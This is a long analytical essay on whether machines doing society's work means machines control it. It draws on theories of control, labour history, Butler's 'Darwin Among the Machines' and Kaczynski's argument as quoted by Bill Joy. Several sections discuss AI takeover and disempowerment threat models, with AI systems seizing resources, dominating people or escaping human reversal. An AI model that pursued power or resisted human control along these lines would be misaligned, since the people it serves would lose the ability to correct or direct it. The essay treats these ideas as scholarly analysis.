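# Whether the mechanisation of work puts machines in control of society

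## What would it mean for machines to dominate a society?

Machines do most of the physical work in industrial societies and a growing share of the clerical, managerial and research work. Some writers, from Samuel Butler in 1863 onward, have concluded from this that machines rule society or soon will. Others reply that a machine that does the work is still a tool of whoever sets its task.

Both sides can agree on every fact about who or what does the work and still disagree about whether machines are in control, because they mean different things by "control". A factory owner with a thousand robots and no employees seems unusually powerful on one view and seems to be the robots' caretaker on the other. Choosing between these views requires defining some terms, and then giving an account of control that does not assume the answer.

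### The basic terms

Mechanisation means replacing human or animal effort with machines, regardless of who decides how the machines are used. A farmer who replaces a team of horses with a tractor has mechanised the work but still chooses the field. Automation means having machines run a process without a person carrying out each step, as on a bottling line that fills, caps and labels bottles while an attendant stands by. An electric drill mechanises a job without automating it, since the carpenter guides the drill for every hole.

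An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a given task through many actions of its own choosing, such as running programs, buying or sending messages. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton divide agency into seven capacities. An agent can represent its surroundings, have goals, attach expected values to possible actions, select among them, plan and monitor itself over time, learn from surprises, and do all this more or less without outside intervention. Each capacity comes in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up is therefore an agent to a low degree, and so is a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef.

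Chai and Railton write that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI agents. A passenger names the destination of a driverless taxi, or an engineer specifies a piece of software, and the system chooses only its sub-goals and its plan. They add that the general idea of agency does not require this arrangement, since people and other animals revise their end goals as well as their sub-goals.

People depend on machines when they would suffer serious loss if the machines stopped. A city depends on its water pumps, although the pumps make no decisions. Delegation means handing a task or decision to a machine while keeping the right to take it back. A driver who lets a navigation program choose the route, for example, can still ignore it at the next junction. Delegation can become dependence, as when a firm keeps the right to take its payroll back from the software but no longer employs anyone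 who could run it by hand.

### Four roles for a machine

A machine may carry out a task, direct workers, make decisions, or choose the aims. This ordering is specific to this reference. It is useful because people arguing about machine rule often start with a machine in one role and draw a conclusion about another.

A mixer may do nearly all the kneading in a bakery without controlling what the bakery produces. The baker picks the recipe, starts the machine and stops it. Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, makes the general point with an electric fan. Once running, the fan goes through a predictable sequence that its own structure fixes, and control usually lies outside it, with a human operator.

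The owner then buys software that sets the shifts. It combines a sales forecast with the staff's stated availability and schedules an assistant for four o'clock on Saturday morning. The assistant receives the machine's output as an instruction. The owner still chose the wage budget and the minimum staffing, and can overrule any line of the rota, though the assistant may see little difference between a rota the owner endorses and one the owner has never read.

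In the next case, a program sets a bakery's prices and orders its ingredients each morning without anyone's approval. The owner, who used to make these decisions, may not know why the price of rye bread went up on Tuesday. The program still serves a purpose the owner chose, such as a certain profit margin or less bread thrown away at closing time.

The last machine is a system that would decide whether the bakery should earn as much as possible, feed the neighbourhood cheaply, or shut and let the premises to somebody else. A person still chooses the aim when the bakery uses the mixer, the rota and the pricing program.

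The machine that does the most work in this bakery has the least control over what happens there, and there is a reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Winning takes up a 1964 suggestion by the British information theorist Donald MacKay that the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. On this test, a signal controls a mechanism only if it has a large effect on what the mechanism does while contributing disproportionately little of the energy or resources. Winning adds that the effect must also vary systematically with some condition that the controller detects. The baker's finger on the mixer's switch fits the description well, since the finger supplies almost none of the force but determines what happens to the dough.

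If that is roughly right, the share of the work that machines do is a poor measure of the control they have, and their horsepower is weak evidence that they rule. A small share isn't reassuring either, because a program that sends a few small signals a day could control a great deal while doing hardly any work by the usual measures.

### What a controller needs

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines control as requiring a controller that wants the controlled thing to be in one state rather than another and can bring it into the preferred state. Causing something is therefore not enough to control it. A drought can ruin a farmer, but it does not control the farm, because it does not want the farm to be in any particular state. In a later lecture, Dennett (2019) also stressed feedback. A pilot on the ground controls a drone only through current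 information about the effects of every joystick push and button press. At the time, he and the philosopher Keith Frankish were developing a thought experiment in which those controls are moved on board, step by step, until the drone is the only agent controlling itself.

The difficulty is with the word "want". Dennett also proposed the intentional stance, the strategy of interpreting an object as an agent with beliefs, desires and rationality. In a memoir in Philosophy Now, he says that one can take this stance toward a person, an animal or a thermostat, which "wants" to keep a certain temperature. If a thermostat wants things in the sense that control requires, then machines have controlled the temperature of most offices for decades, and the condition excludes far less than it seemed to.

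Winning offers a way to resist that. A feedback device's causal disposition to move toward its set-point is enough to explain how it works, even if engineers and biologists call the set-point its "goal". He calls control closed-ended when a fixed relation links input to output, and open-ended when the controller reliably selects the appropriate intervention because it is appropriate. A thermostat's control is closed-ended, while a baker who works out what to do about dough that is too wet exercises open-ended control, at least as people ordinarily describe bakers. The pricing program is harder to classify, and becomes more so the better it copes with situations its designers never foresaw.

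In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the writing on humans losing control to AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals and then reach them reliably, where each goal must be plausibly within reach and must not be bound to come about anyway. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, and they avoid having to say what wanting is. Nobody controls the sunrise, since the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and someone who buys a lottery ticket does not control the outcome even if the ticket wins.

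Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal an entity and whatever the entity uses to reach it a system, and the two may overlap. In the Apollo programme, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was also part of the system that got him there. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose body such as the world's mathematicians. An AI can also be an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough. Chin and colleagues do not ask whether the AI is conscious. They use "desire" in a functional sense, as when we say that a corporation wants profit.

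Being in control then has four requirements.

The entity must be able to set and reset goals. Someone who fails to get one job, for example, can apply for another or retire early. Goals form a hierarchy, from ideals at the top through strategic and tactical goals to operational ones at the bottom. An entity that could revise only its operational goals would have limited control.

The system must sense, decide and act in a working loop, with each round of sensing picking up the effects of the last action. Its decisions must rest on an adequate model of its surroundings. This requirement draws on a 1970 theorem from cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

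It also needs enough capacity to meet disturbances. Ashby named this the law of requisite variety in 1956, meaning that a system's range of responses has to match the range of things that can go wrong. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a boiler powerful enough for a blizzard is no use in one if its settings never let it run at full power.

Lastly, the goals of the subsystems must fit the goals of the whole. Two goals are aligned when actions toward one help to achieve the other, and misaligned when those actions endanger it. Many goals are unrelated. For example, a driver who learns the guitar outside working hours neither helps nor hinders the delivery firm's goals by doing so.

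A thermostat wired to a heater can meet three of the four conditions. It has a loop, it has no subsystem working at cross-purposes, and it has the capacity, provided that the heater is strong enough and the thermostat measures often enough. But it cannot set a goal. Somebody chose 20 degrees, and the device cannot conclude that the room would be better cold or that heating it is a waste of money. So the person who set the dial controls the temperature, even while asleep, although the thermostat determines when the heater runs. This answer is firmer than the one Dennett's condition gives, and it doesn't require a theory of desire.

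A power company is a larger case of the same kind. Suppose its board aims to keep a region supplied at a tolerable price, and can change the price target or decide to close a coal plant. The company's loop runs from meters and line sensors through dispatch software, which selects the power stations to run, to the generators and switches. Its capacity is the reserve it can call on during the coldest evening of the year if the largest station fails. Alignment concerns the goals its parts pursue, so a trading desk that earns bonuses by selling off the reserve is misaligned.

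Machines make nearly all of this company's moment-to-moment decisions, and some of its protective switches open faster than any person could react. By Chin and colleagues' account, the company is still in control as long as the four requirements hold. It could lose control if any of them failed. The board might keep voting for targets that no remaining engineer knows how to enter into the dispatch software. Sensors might show an overheating line as healthy, or a storm might take out more stations than the reserve can cover. The software might also cut costs by running the reserve down. Only this last case involves a machine working toward something the board would reject, and even then it is pursuing a cost target that people gave it.

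Delegation is not in itself a loss of control, and it can be a gain. A shepherd, for example, moves the flock by letting the dog deal with the individual sheep. The paper describes a trade-off between latitude and alignment: the more freedom a subsystem has to deal with trouble, the more room it has to work against the whole. This is why a delivery firm rarely gives its drivers unlimited discretion. But too little freedom also does damage. The paper cites the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) for a "control paradox", in which an organisation that holds on to low-level control loses control over what matters more to it.

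Some social theorists would reject the question. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that nobody controls a political system or a public debate. Outsiders can only perturb such systems, which go on reproducing themselves by their own logic. If they are right, machines will never control a society, because nothing does. Chin and colleagues reply that observing how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, which Watson and Brezovec recommend in place of control, is already a modest form of control. That seems right, but it also means that human control over a whole society was always partial, so evidence that people today cannot fully steer an economy or a state is not yet evidence that they have lost any control.

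In what follows, control means the ability to set attainable goals, change them and reliably achieve them.

### In control of what, and who is

Chin and colleagues draw two consequences from their definition, and both change how the question about machines has to run.

Control is always relative to some person or group and to some level. A delivery company controls whether its parcels arrive in the allotted time. It does not control how the driver takes a corner, though it can influence this indirectly through rules and bonuses. The driver controls the truck but has no say in which customers the company seeks. An entity can even control a goal without controlling one of its sub-goals, or the reverse.

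The claim that humans are in control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what they control. In the bakery, the assistant has lost some control over her Saturdays since the rota software arrived, while the owner has probably gained some because the wage bill is easier to predict. Describing this as the machine taking control would miss the transfer from the assistant to the owner. Control can also differ between daily and yearly decisions. With the pricing program, the owner no longer controls the price of rye on a given Tuesday but still controls the margin for the year, and may control it better than before.

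The other consequence is that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Control in the sense of getting what one sets out to get can disappear, whereas lost command over a thing would presumably pass to another party. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence that AI systems generated, and research journals swamped with fake submissions. Such a court can no longer reliably achieve its goal of reaching sound verdicts, because it receives more fake evidence than it can check, yet no AI system has taken over the court or has any use for it. Chin and colleagues add that losses of this kind require nothing close to superintelligence and have long been possible.

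Evidence that people are losing control of an institution is therefore not evidence that machines have gained control of it, which has to be shown separately.

### Three ways for people to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines that further claim by asking what would follow for people if AI systems acquired great power. He separates three forms of human disempowerment, starting from an old distinction between power over someone and power to do things. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not, and power to do things is a capacity for a broad range of actions.

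Domination is illegitimate power over people, so a basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the team's consent and for its good, does not dominate the players. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he points to whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or ignore those interests. An AI system that ran a region's food supply and could make the inhabitants work on whatever terms suited its own ends would dominate them. On one view Bales discusses, it would dominate them even if it never gave an order, because having the ability is enough.

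Incapacitation means undermining people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, including their capacity to get food and shelter or form social ties. If AI systems acquired so much land and energy that people could no longer secure enough to live on, the systems would incapacitate them without having to give any commands.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say. A human dictator does not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, however badly the subjects fare, because a human still makes the decisions.

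Bales uses these distinctions to show a gap in the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. The argument assumes that one party's gain in power is another's loss. This is true of domination, since whoever dominates must dominate somebody, but not of the power to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains a great deal of power to do things, and so do the patients. The inference from machines doing the work to machines being in control has a similar gap. The capacity to do the work is also power to do things, and its growth takes nothing from people until some further step occurs.

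Bales describes further steps machines might take. They might compete with people for scarce resources, make the world less habitable, or seek power over people to direct their labour or stop them interfering. The last of these probably requires machines strong enough to compel people but weak enough to gain from their work or be threatened by their resistance. He thinks the most radical outcomes depend on AI systems with goals that span long periods and large scales, and he considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. He concludes that the matter is unsettled, but leans toward scepticism about takeover.

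Bales's definitions make it possible to sort his three forms by whether they need a machine with aims. He does not sort them this way, and he assumes goal-driven systems for most of the paper. The distinction affects everything that follows.

A machine needs aims, or something that functions like them, to dominate people. Getting people to do what they otherwise would not is a form of control, and on Dennett's condition a controller has to favour one state over another. When a locked door stops people from leaving a room, it is the jailer who dominates them. A machine without aims can likewise be an instrument of domination, in which case we have to ask who is dominating people through it.

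Machines could incapacitate people without intending them any harm. Bales observes in a footnote that many systems outside human control, each taking a small amount of resources, might together leave people without enough, as a plague of locusts strips a field.

Disenfranchisement is the contested case. A single system that set out to direct civilisation would need a very broad aim. But in another footnote Bales allows that many systems with narrow goals might together cause disenfranchisement without any of them aiming at it. He sets this possibility aside because modelling the interactions would take a separate paper. He also says that, separately from takeover, people could be disempowered if the spread of AI made the world so complex that they struggled to understand it and shape what happens. Pricing, lending and hiring programs could in principle determine most of what happens in an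 economy while each did only its own small job. The definitions of Dennett and of Chin and colleagues suggest that nobody, rather than the machines, would control such an economy.

### Machine dominance

From here on, machine dominance means that machines, rather than people, determine a society's main economic and political outcomes and that people cannot reverse this.

Domination in this sense is close to disenfranchisement, but it applies to one society and must be irreversible. The definition leaves open whether the machines have aims, so the economy of small programs could qualify if nobody could change its course. "Not people" excludes rule by a few owners who use machines to govern, since people would still be in control. "Main" excludes lesser influences, such as the price of rye. "Determine" is the vaguest term, but formal measures of who decides a collective choice can make it more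 precise.

The condition that people "cannot reverse it" distinguishes dominance from delegation, and it is also a matter of degree. People may have the legal right to take a decision back but lack the skill, or they may have both but be unable to do it without causing hardship that no government could impose and survive. If people could take decisions back only by accepting mass hunger, their society would be very close to dominance, whatever their constitutional rights. The definition doesn't mention mechanisation, and dependence matters only because it can make reversal cause such hardship.

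## How much of the world's work do machines already do?

People who claim that machines control society usually start from how much work machines do. They are right that machines do most physical work, since engines and motors supply nearly all the force that industrial societies use to lift, cut, dig and carry. Office work is harder to measure, and any total for all work depends on the unit of measurement.

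### Muscle, engines and robots

Machines began to replace muscle long before steam. The waterwheel, the windmill and the sailing ship were the first to do so on a large scale, and they could do far more work than people or animals, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. Yet as late as 1850, four older sources of energy, chiefly people and animals, still supplied over 80% of the energy used for work in the United States, according to a rough figure in *Technology*, a set of university teaching notes.

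In 1910 about a fifth of American farmland went to feeding working animals, according to Visualizing Energy. The engines that replaced them were far stronger. A labourer can sustain roughly 75 watts of useful power through a working day, about a tenth of a horsepower, so a 100-horsepower tractor at full power matches about a thousand labourers.

Farm machinery, along with better seed and fertiliser, has greatly reduced the share of people needed to grow food. Roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, about 40% in 1900 and under 2% today. According to *Mechanization Takes Command* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019), nearly all American manufacturing at the start of the nineteenth century took place in artisan shops, where an owner and perhaps an assistant or two made things by hand with simple tools. Over the century, the work moved to powered machines.

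Industrial robots are a small and recent part of this. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted a record 5 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation's later figures (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has 1,066 per 10,000, or roughly one for every nine.

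The federation counts only machines that meet an international standard, which requires an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three programmable axes. Power looms and combine harvesters do not qualify. The count is therefore good evidence of how fast one flexible kind of machine is spreading, but very weak evidence of how much of the world's work machines do.

### The weavers

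A machine can take over nearly all of a job without eliminating the need for workers. The economist James Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose.

Suppose a town sells 1,000 yards of cloth a week and each yard takes an hour to weave. That is enough work for 20 weavers at 50 hours a week each. If the looms then cut the time per yard to 2% of an hour, a little over a minute, the same 1,000 yards take 20 hours, less than half of one weaver's week. To keep all 20 weavers busy, the town has to sell 50,000 yards a week, and to employ 30 it has to sell 75,000.

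If machines cut the labour needed for a yard of cloth to a fiftieth, the number of weavers a town needs depends on how buyers respond to cheaper cloth. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If this elasticity, e, is constant and the price also falls to a fiftieth, sales grow by a factor of 50^e. Each yard takes a fiftieth of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 50^(e − 1). The town needs as many weavers as before if e is 1, nearly 50% more if e is 1.1, and about a third fewer if e is 0.9.

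The price of real cloth also had to cover cotton and looms. If weavers' pay had made up half of the price, the looms could have cut the price only by about half. For that cut alone to raise sales fiftyfold, the elasticity of demand would have had to be close to 6. Cheaper yarn, rising incomes and growing populations would otherwise have had to account for much of the rest of the rise. Bessen stresses the chain from lower labour cost to lower price to higher demand, which was probably necessary but, on these figures, probably not sufficient.

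Factories also took some of their new sales from hand weavers. Bessen counts factory jobs, which were rare when the century began. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) find that within a few decades a smaller number of power-loom workers, on lower wages and in dangerous conditions, replaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid artisan weavers. The two accounts can both be true because they count different people over different periods, but the claim that the number of weavers rose is safe only for factory weavers.

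The artisan weavers had benefited earlier, when mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, but they lost out when factory machines took over weaving itself, according to a summary of the same research by MIT's Stone Center (2026). Factory pay stagnated for decades before rising sharply late in the century. Bessen attributes the rise partly to the value of skills the looms had not replaced, such as coordinating work across several looms at once.

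Looms also account for only part of the 98%. His earlier paper, *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), finds that much of the labour saving in cotton weaving came from what weavers learned, and only part from inventions. Weavers who learned to tend more looms produced more cloth per hour on the same machines.

Job growth did not last either. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studies two centuries of American textiles, steel and cars and finds that employment grew along with productivity as long as demand was highly elastic. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, the elasticity of demand (e in the example) fell below 1, and further savings in labour reduced employment.

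### Offices

According to Bessen's 2015 account, cash machines took over some of bank tellers' most common tasks, and the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Based on those two changes alone, the total number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7%, compared with 35% per branch. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time on customers whose needs a machine could not meet.

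AI is spreading through offices that have long used accounting software and cash machines. About 18% of American firms told the US Census Bureau in November 2025 that they were using AI, and about 22% did in July 2026. *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

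These surveys count firms that use AI, so a five-person shop where somebody drafts letters with a chatbot adds as much to the Census figure as an insurer that has handed over half its claims work. If 22% of firms use AI, it could be doing 2% of office work or, less plausibly, 40%. AI's share of the work is far higher inside the AI laboratories. The surveys also leave out office machinery that nobody calls AI, such as the payroll program that replaced a room of clerks a generation ago. They are good evidence that adoption is rising, but not of how much work machines have taken over.

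### A share of what?

Measured by energy, the looms in the weaving town do nearly all the work, because they throw the shuttle and pack the threads. By this measure, machines have done more work than people in most rich countries for generations.

Counting tasks gives a lower figure, but a less stable one, because it depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If weaving is a single task, the loom does it, but if mending broken threads, judging the cloth and watching several looms at once are counted separately, the weaver still does most of the tasks. Forecasts have the same problem. Bessen cites a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47% of American employment in occupations at high risk of automation within a decade or so. He replied that a computer can perform some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. The decade has passed, and far fewer than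 half of American jobs have disappeared.

Measuring a machine's share of the work in hours means comparing it with a hypothetical total. The town's 30 weavers work 1,500 hours a week, and weaving the same cloth by hand would take 75,000 hours, so by this measure the looms do 98% of the work. But nobody would have worked most of those 75,000 hours, because at the old price the town sold only 1,000 yards. The cheaper the machine makes the product, the more of the total is hypothetical.

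Wages are a different measure. Nobody pays a loom, so the money that no longer goes to weavers goes to the owner, the loom-maker or the customer. How it is divided depends on bargaining and competition as well as on who or what did the weaving. If work is measured by decisions, the loom's share is almost nothing, because people choose the pattern, the price and the customers, and decide whether to close the mill.

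It is therefore accurate to say that machines do 98% of the weaving but make none of the decisions about it. The share of decisions that machines make matters most to the question of control, but nobody publishes regular statistics on it.

### An argument from 1933

Two British economists argued over where mechanisation was heading in the weekly *Spectator* in May 1933, during the Depression. Dennis Robertson (1933), in *Is Mechanization a Danger?*, feared for the economic value of labour. He challenged John Hicks's reassuring argument that firms mechanise because capital has become plentiful and cheap, and that when one ingredient of production becomes plentiful, the others gain as a group. Robertson pointed out that the others include the business owners, who hire both labour and savings. If machines mostly compete with workers, the owners could collect the whole gain while wages fell.

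Robertson borrowed an extreme case from the economist Arthur Pigou, in which the only equipment people know how to build is a monster that exactly duplicates a manual worker and can do nothing else. Pigou thought most real capital was different, since railways, ships and factory buildings are tools for people to work with. Robertson suspected that invention was now moving toward machines like the monster. He thought this would probably leave large groups of workers almost economically worthless for long periods over the next half-century.

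T. E. Gregory (1933), in *Mechanization and Progress*, answered him a week later. He granted that machines put people out of work and that particular groups had suffered undeserved hardship. But he thought that people who looked only at lost jobs missed how far machines change the economy. The telegraph, for instance, displaced nobody when it first appeared, because no one had been doing its work. He also noted that the age of mechanisation was the age of "the ideal of working-class emancipation", and that most people had lived in some form of slavery or serfdom until machinery helped them.

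*A Mechanised World* (*Otago Daily Times*, 1933), which summarised the article for readers in New Zealand, left out the word "ideal" and so turned Gregory's remark into a claim that workers had actually been freed in the machine age. His own claim is weaker and easier to defend, but it still describes only a coincidence in time, and there are large exceptions. Britain's mechanised cotton mills ran on cotton that enslaved people grew in the American South, and slavery there expanded as the mills' demand grew.

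Marx and John Stuart Mill, who lived closer to the time of the early factories, both thought machinery was making working lives worse. According to Spencer's *Technology and work* (2023), they believed hours had lengthened, and Marx thought workers had to organise in unions to get any share of the benefit. This is compatible with Gregory's view if machines made emancipation possible but people had to win it by other means. The coincidence he describes seems to support no more than that.

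Robertson's forecast was largely wrong about labour as a whole. According to Skidelsky's *The Machine Age* (2023), average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, and the full-time working week has shortened from about 50 hours to 40. Robertson was more accurate about particular groups. Bessen counts 5 million American manufacturing jobs lost over three decades, although growth elsewhere replaced that number of jobs.

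### From muscle to mind

Throughout this mechanisation, people went on choosing what the machines were for. The clearest evidence comes from the Second World War. American car factories were among the most mechanised workplaces in the world, and in 1942 the government stopped them making cars for civilians and had them make tanks, trucks and aircraft instead. Within months, people had given new aims to an economy whose machines already did most of the heavy work. People never had an equal say in such choices. The artisan weavers had little say in what happened to them, but other people, the mill owners, customers and legislators, made those decisions.

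Skidelsky would object that this understates what machines have done. He argues that people used tools for most of history without living in a machine age, and that machines now determine the conditions of human life. He may well be right, but machines could do that without controlling society, just as a drought can determine a farmer's conditions without controlling the farm.

A more serious reason for doubt is that looms and tractors took over only the first of the four roles, carrying out a task, and left people to direct, decide and choose the aim. Nearly two centuries of mechanised physical work therefore provide little evidence about machines that can fill the other roles. As looms improved, coordination and judgement became more valuable, and the tellers' remaining work was dealing with people. AI systems are now taking on both kinds of work. In 2015 Bessen expected human reassurance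 and understanding to stay valuable in commerce because computer scientists did not expect machines to acquire such abilities soon. The history of weaving provides no evidence for that forecast about technology.

A 98% saving in labour leaves employment unchanged if sales rise fiftyfold, and a 99.9% saving requires a thousandfold rise. If the saving reaches 100%, no rise in sales brings the jobs back. The factory weavers kept their jobs because the machine could not do the last 2% of the work, whereas Pigou's monster could do all of it.

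Office machines are a partial precedent for the mechanisation of mental work. Payroll programs and cash machines have calculated, checked and recorded payments for decades, and people still decide where banks open branches. But those programs follow steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, whereas an AI agent chooses many of its own steps.

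## Does depending on machines put them in charge?

Mill owners and bank managers still decided what their machines did, but most soon could not run their businesses without them. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, suggested that such dependence turns machines into masters. In June 1863, having recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius and warned its readers that they were creating their own successors.

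### Butler's argument

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. They evolve because people keep the useful designs and drop the others. Without the jokes, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. More people every day spend their lives tending machines and developing better ones.
2. Machines improve far faster than animals or plants, and people are giving them a power of self-regulation that will do for them what intellect has done for humans.
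3. People can no longer destroy the machines.
4. People therefore already serve the machines, which will in time hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. He then says that anyone who thinks this impossible has admitted that people's servitude to machines has begun.

His own comparison with farm animals weakens the argument. He predicts that people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he expects the machines to treat people kindly because they will need people to build and repair them, just as people need livestock. If every animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he says, the loss of human life would be fearful. But although people depend on their cattle, and farmers spend their lives feeding, doctoring and breeding them, farmers still decide which ones go to slaughter. By this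 comparison, depending on machines and tending them would not show that people had become their servants.

Butler also grants that people and machines depend on each other. Until machines can reproduce, they rely entirely on people for the survival of their kind. If depending on something put it in charge, people would have at least as good a claim to rule machines as machines would have to rule people.

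The remaining premise is about improvement. A machine that regulated itself as well as a person does might come to rule, but it would do so because of its abilities and aims, and a society could depend completely on machines without such abilities or aims.

### The fuller version and the reply

Butler expanded the letter into "The Book of the Machines", part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator finds a hidden country whose people gave up advanced machinery centuries earlier, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, identifies nine lines of argument in it, counting the reply. Several concern whether machines could be conscious, but he considers human dependence on machines the central point.

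The treatise describes a mechanism that the letter does not. Steam power let the population grow, so suddenly losing it would leave people worse off than before they had it, as though the population had doubled with no more food to share. People use the gain from each machine to build a way of life that needs the machine, and going back becomes harder without anybody deciding that it should. The treatise predicts that the change will be so gradual that people's wishes and the machines' never clash.

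He also argues that engines already have servants, among them stokers, miners and coal merchants, and that a train driver is less free to stop his engine than he thinks. The driver stops when the signalman tells him to, when something blocks the line, or when his training requires it, and the railway company pays him if he does this properly and sacks him if he doesn't. Apart from the blocked line, all of these constraints come from other people, so the driver's master is the company rather than the engine.

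In the novel, the opponents of machinery win a civil war that kills about half the population, and then destroy the more complicated machines. By the test in the 1863 letter, the Erewhonians had not been slaves to their machines, because they were able to destroy them. But few societies would knowingly accept so many deaths, and the freedom to give up machines is not worth much if using it kills half the population.

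Butler has another Erewhonian writer reply that machines are limbs outside the body. A spade extends the hand, spectacles extend the eye and a pocket-book extends the memory. The writer calls man "a machinate mammal" and describes a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Atmore takes the point to be that the case against machines mistakenly treats people and their machines as two parties, when they are one and so neither can rule the other. On this view, people can depend on machines without being ruled by them, just as they depend on their hearts.

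The idea that machines are extra limbs works well for the spade but is harder to apply to the train. Passengers share the train without deciding where it goes, and the Erewhonian writer himself observes that only people who can pay the fare can use it. A person can come to depend on a limb that somebody else moves. The reply therefore rules out control by the train itself, but the railway company could still control the people who depend on it.

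### How serious was Butler?

Readers have disagreed about this since the novel appeared. SF Encyclopedia's *Butler, Samuel* calls the ban on machines part of a harsh parody of Darwin, meant to reduce the theory of evolution to absurdity. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he professes the deepest admiration for Darwin and hints that he was aiming at a different book, one that misused analogy. He had told Darwin in 1865, in a letter printed in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), that the *Origin* had thoroughly fascinated him. He wrote to Darwin again in May 1872, saying that the target was Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* and that he had first developed the idea about machines for fun.

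In a later preface, from 1901, Butler recalls a second newspaper article that treated machines from another point of view, almost certainly the one about limbs. He says it led him to a theory of life he still believed "to be quite sound". If it was that article, he was more serious about the reply than about the argument. Atmore calls it moot how seriously he expected anyone to take the novel. Some readers have taken it seriously, including the historian George Dyson. According to Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing*, Dyson sides more with Butler than with Darwin on how living things and their machines evolve. The argument is no better or worse for having begun as a joke, but it is a mistake to cite Butler as a man who simply believed that machines would take over.

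### Machines that nobody dares switch off

A more careful version reached a wide audience in 2000 in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) quotes a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

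Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines take over one decision after another because the results are better, with no surrender to the machines or seizure of power by them. Society grows more complex, until nobody can make the decisions that keep it running. By then people cannot turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide", and Kaczynski concludes that the machines are in effective control.

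This argument is stronger than Butler's because its machines have moved from carrying out tasks to making decisions, and a sensible person might take each step. Joy put the passage and others like it to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In Butler's treatise, the same forecast is a reason for alarm.

Kaczynski also describes another possibility, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines. Machines would do all the work in that case too, so ordinary people would depend on them just as heavily. If people can be equally dependent under rule by machines or rule by an elite, their dependence doesn't show which one rules.

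Being able to switch a machine off is also a poor test of control. The crew of an airliner over the Atlantic cannot shut down the engines without endangering everyone aboard, but they still decide where to land. Kaczynski's argument requires people to have lost the ability to change what machines do as well as the ability to stop them. He thinks they would lose both because the decisions would be so complex. But choosing a goal generally takes less understanding than working out how to reach it. For example, airline passengers can choose a destination without knowing how to fly a plane.

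Kaczynski could answer that people who don't understand the machines' decisions cannot tell whether the machines are working towards the goal they were given. I think this worry is too simple for a single machine with a visible output, but it is serious for an economy. Passengers can look out of the window to see where they have landed, whereas a government that set machines to reduce poverty might have only the machines' own statistics to go by. If people can no longer check results independently, they may lose control even if they keep the right to set goals and no machine gains control.

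### A machine with nobody in charge

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster imagined a society that depends on a worldwide Machine. People live underground, each in a small room, and the Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation at the press of a button. They send complaints to a Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which says it will forward them to a Central Committee.

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Central Committee, which appears to rule, announces the great changes of the period under a pressure whose source nobody knows. Forster says it no more causes those changes than kings caused wars. The engineers who understood the whole system have died, and each of their successors has mastered only part of the instructions they left. The Machine is still a human tool in theory, but most people worship it, and they serve it more efficiently and understand it less every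 year.

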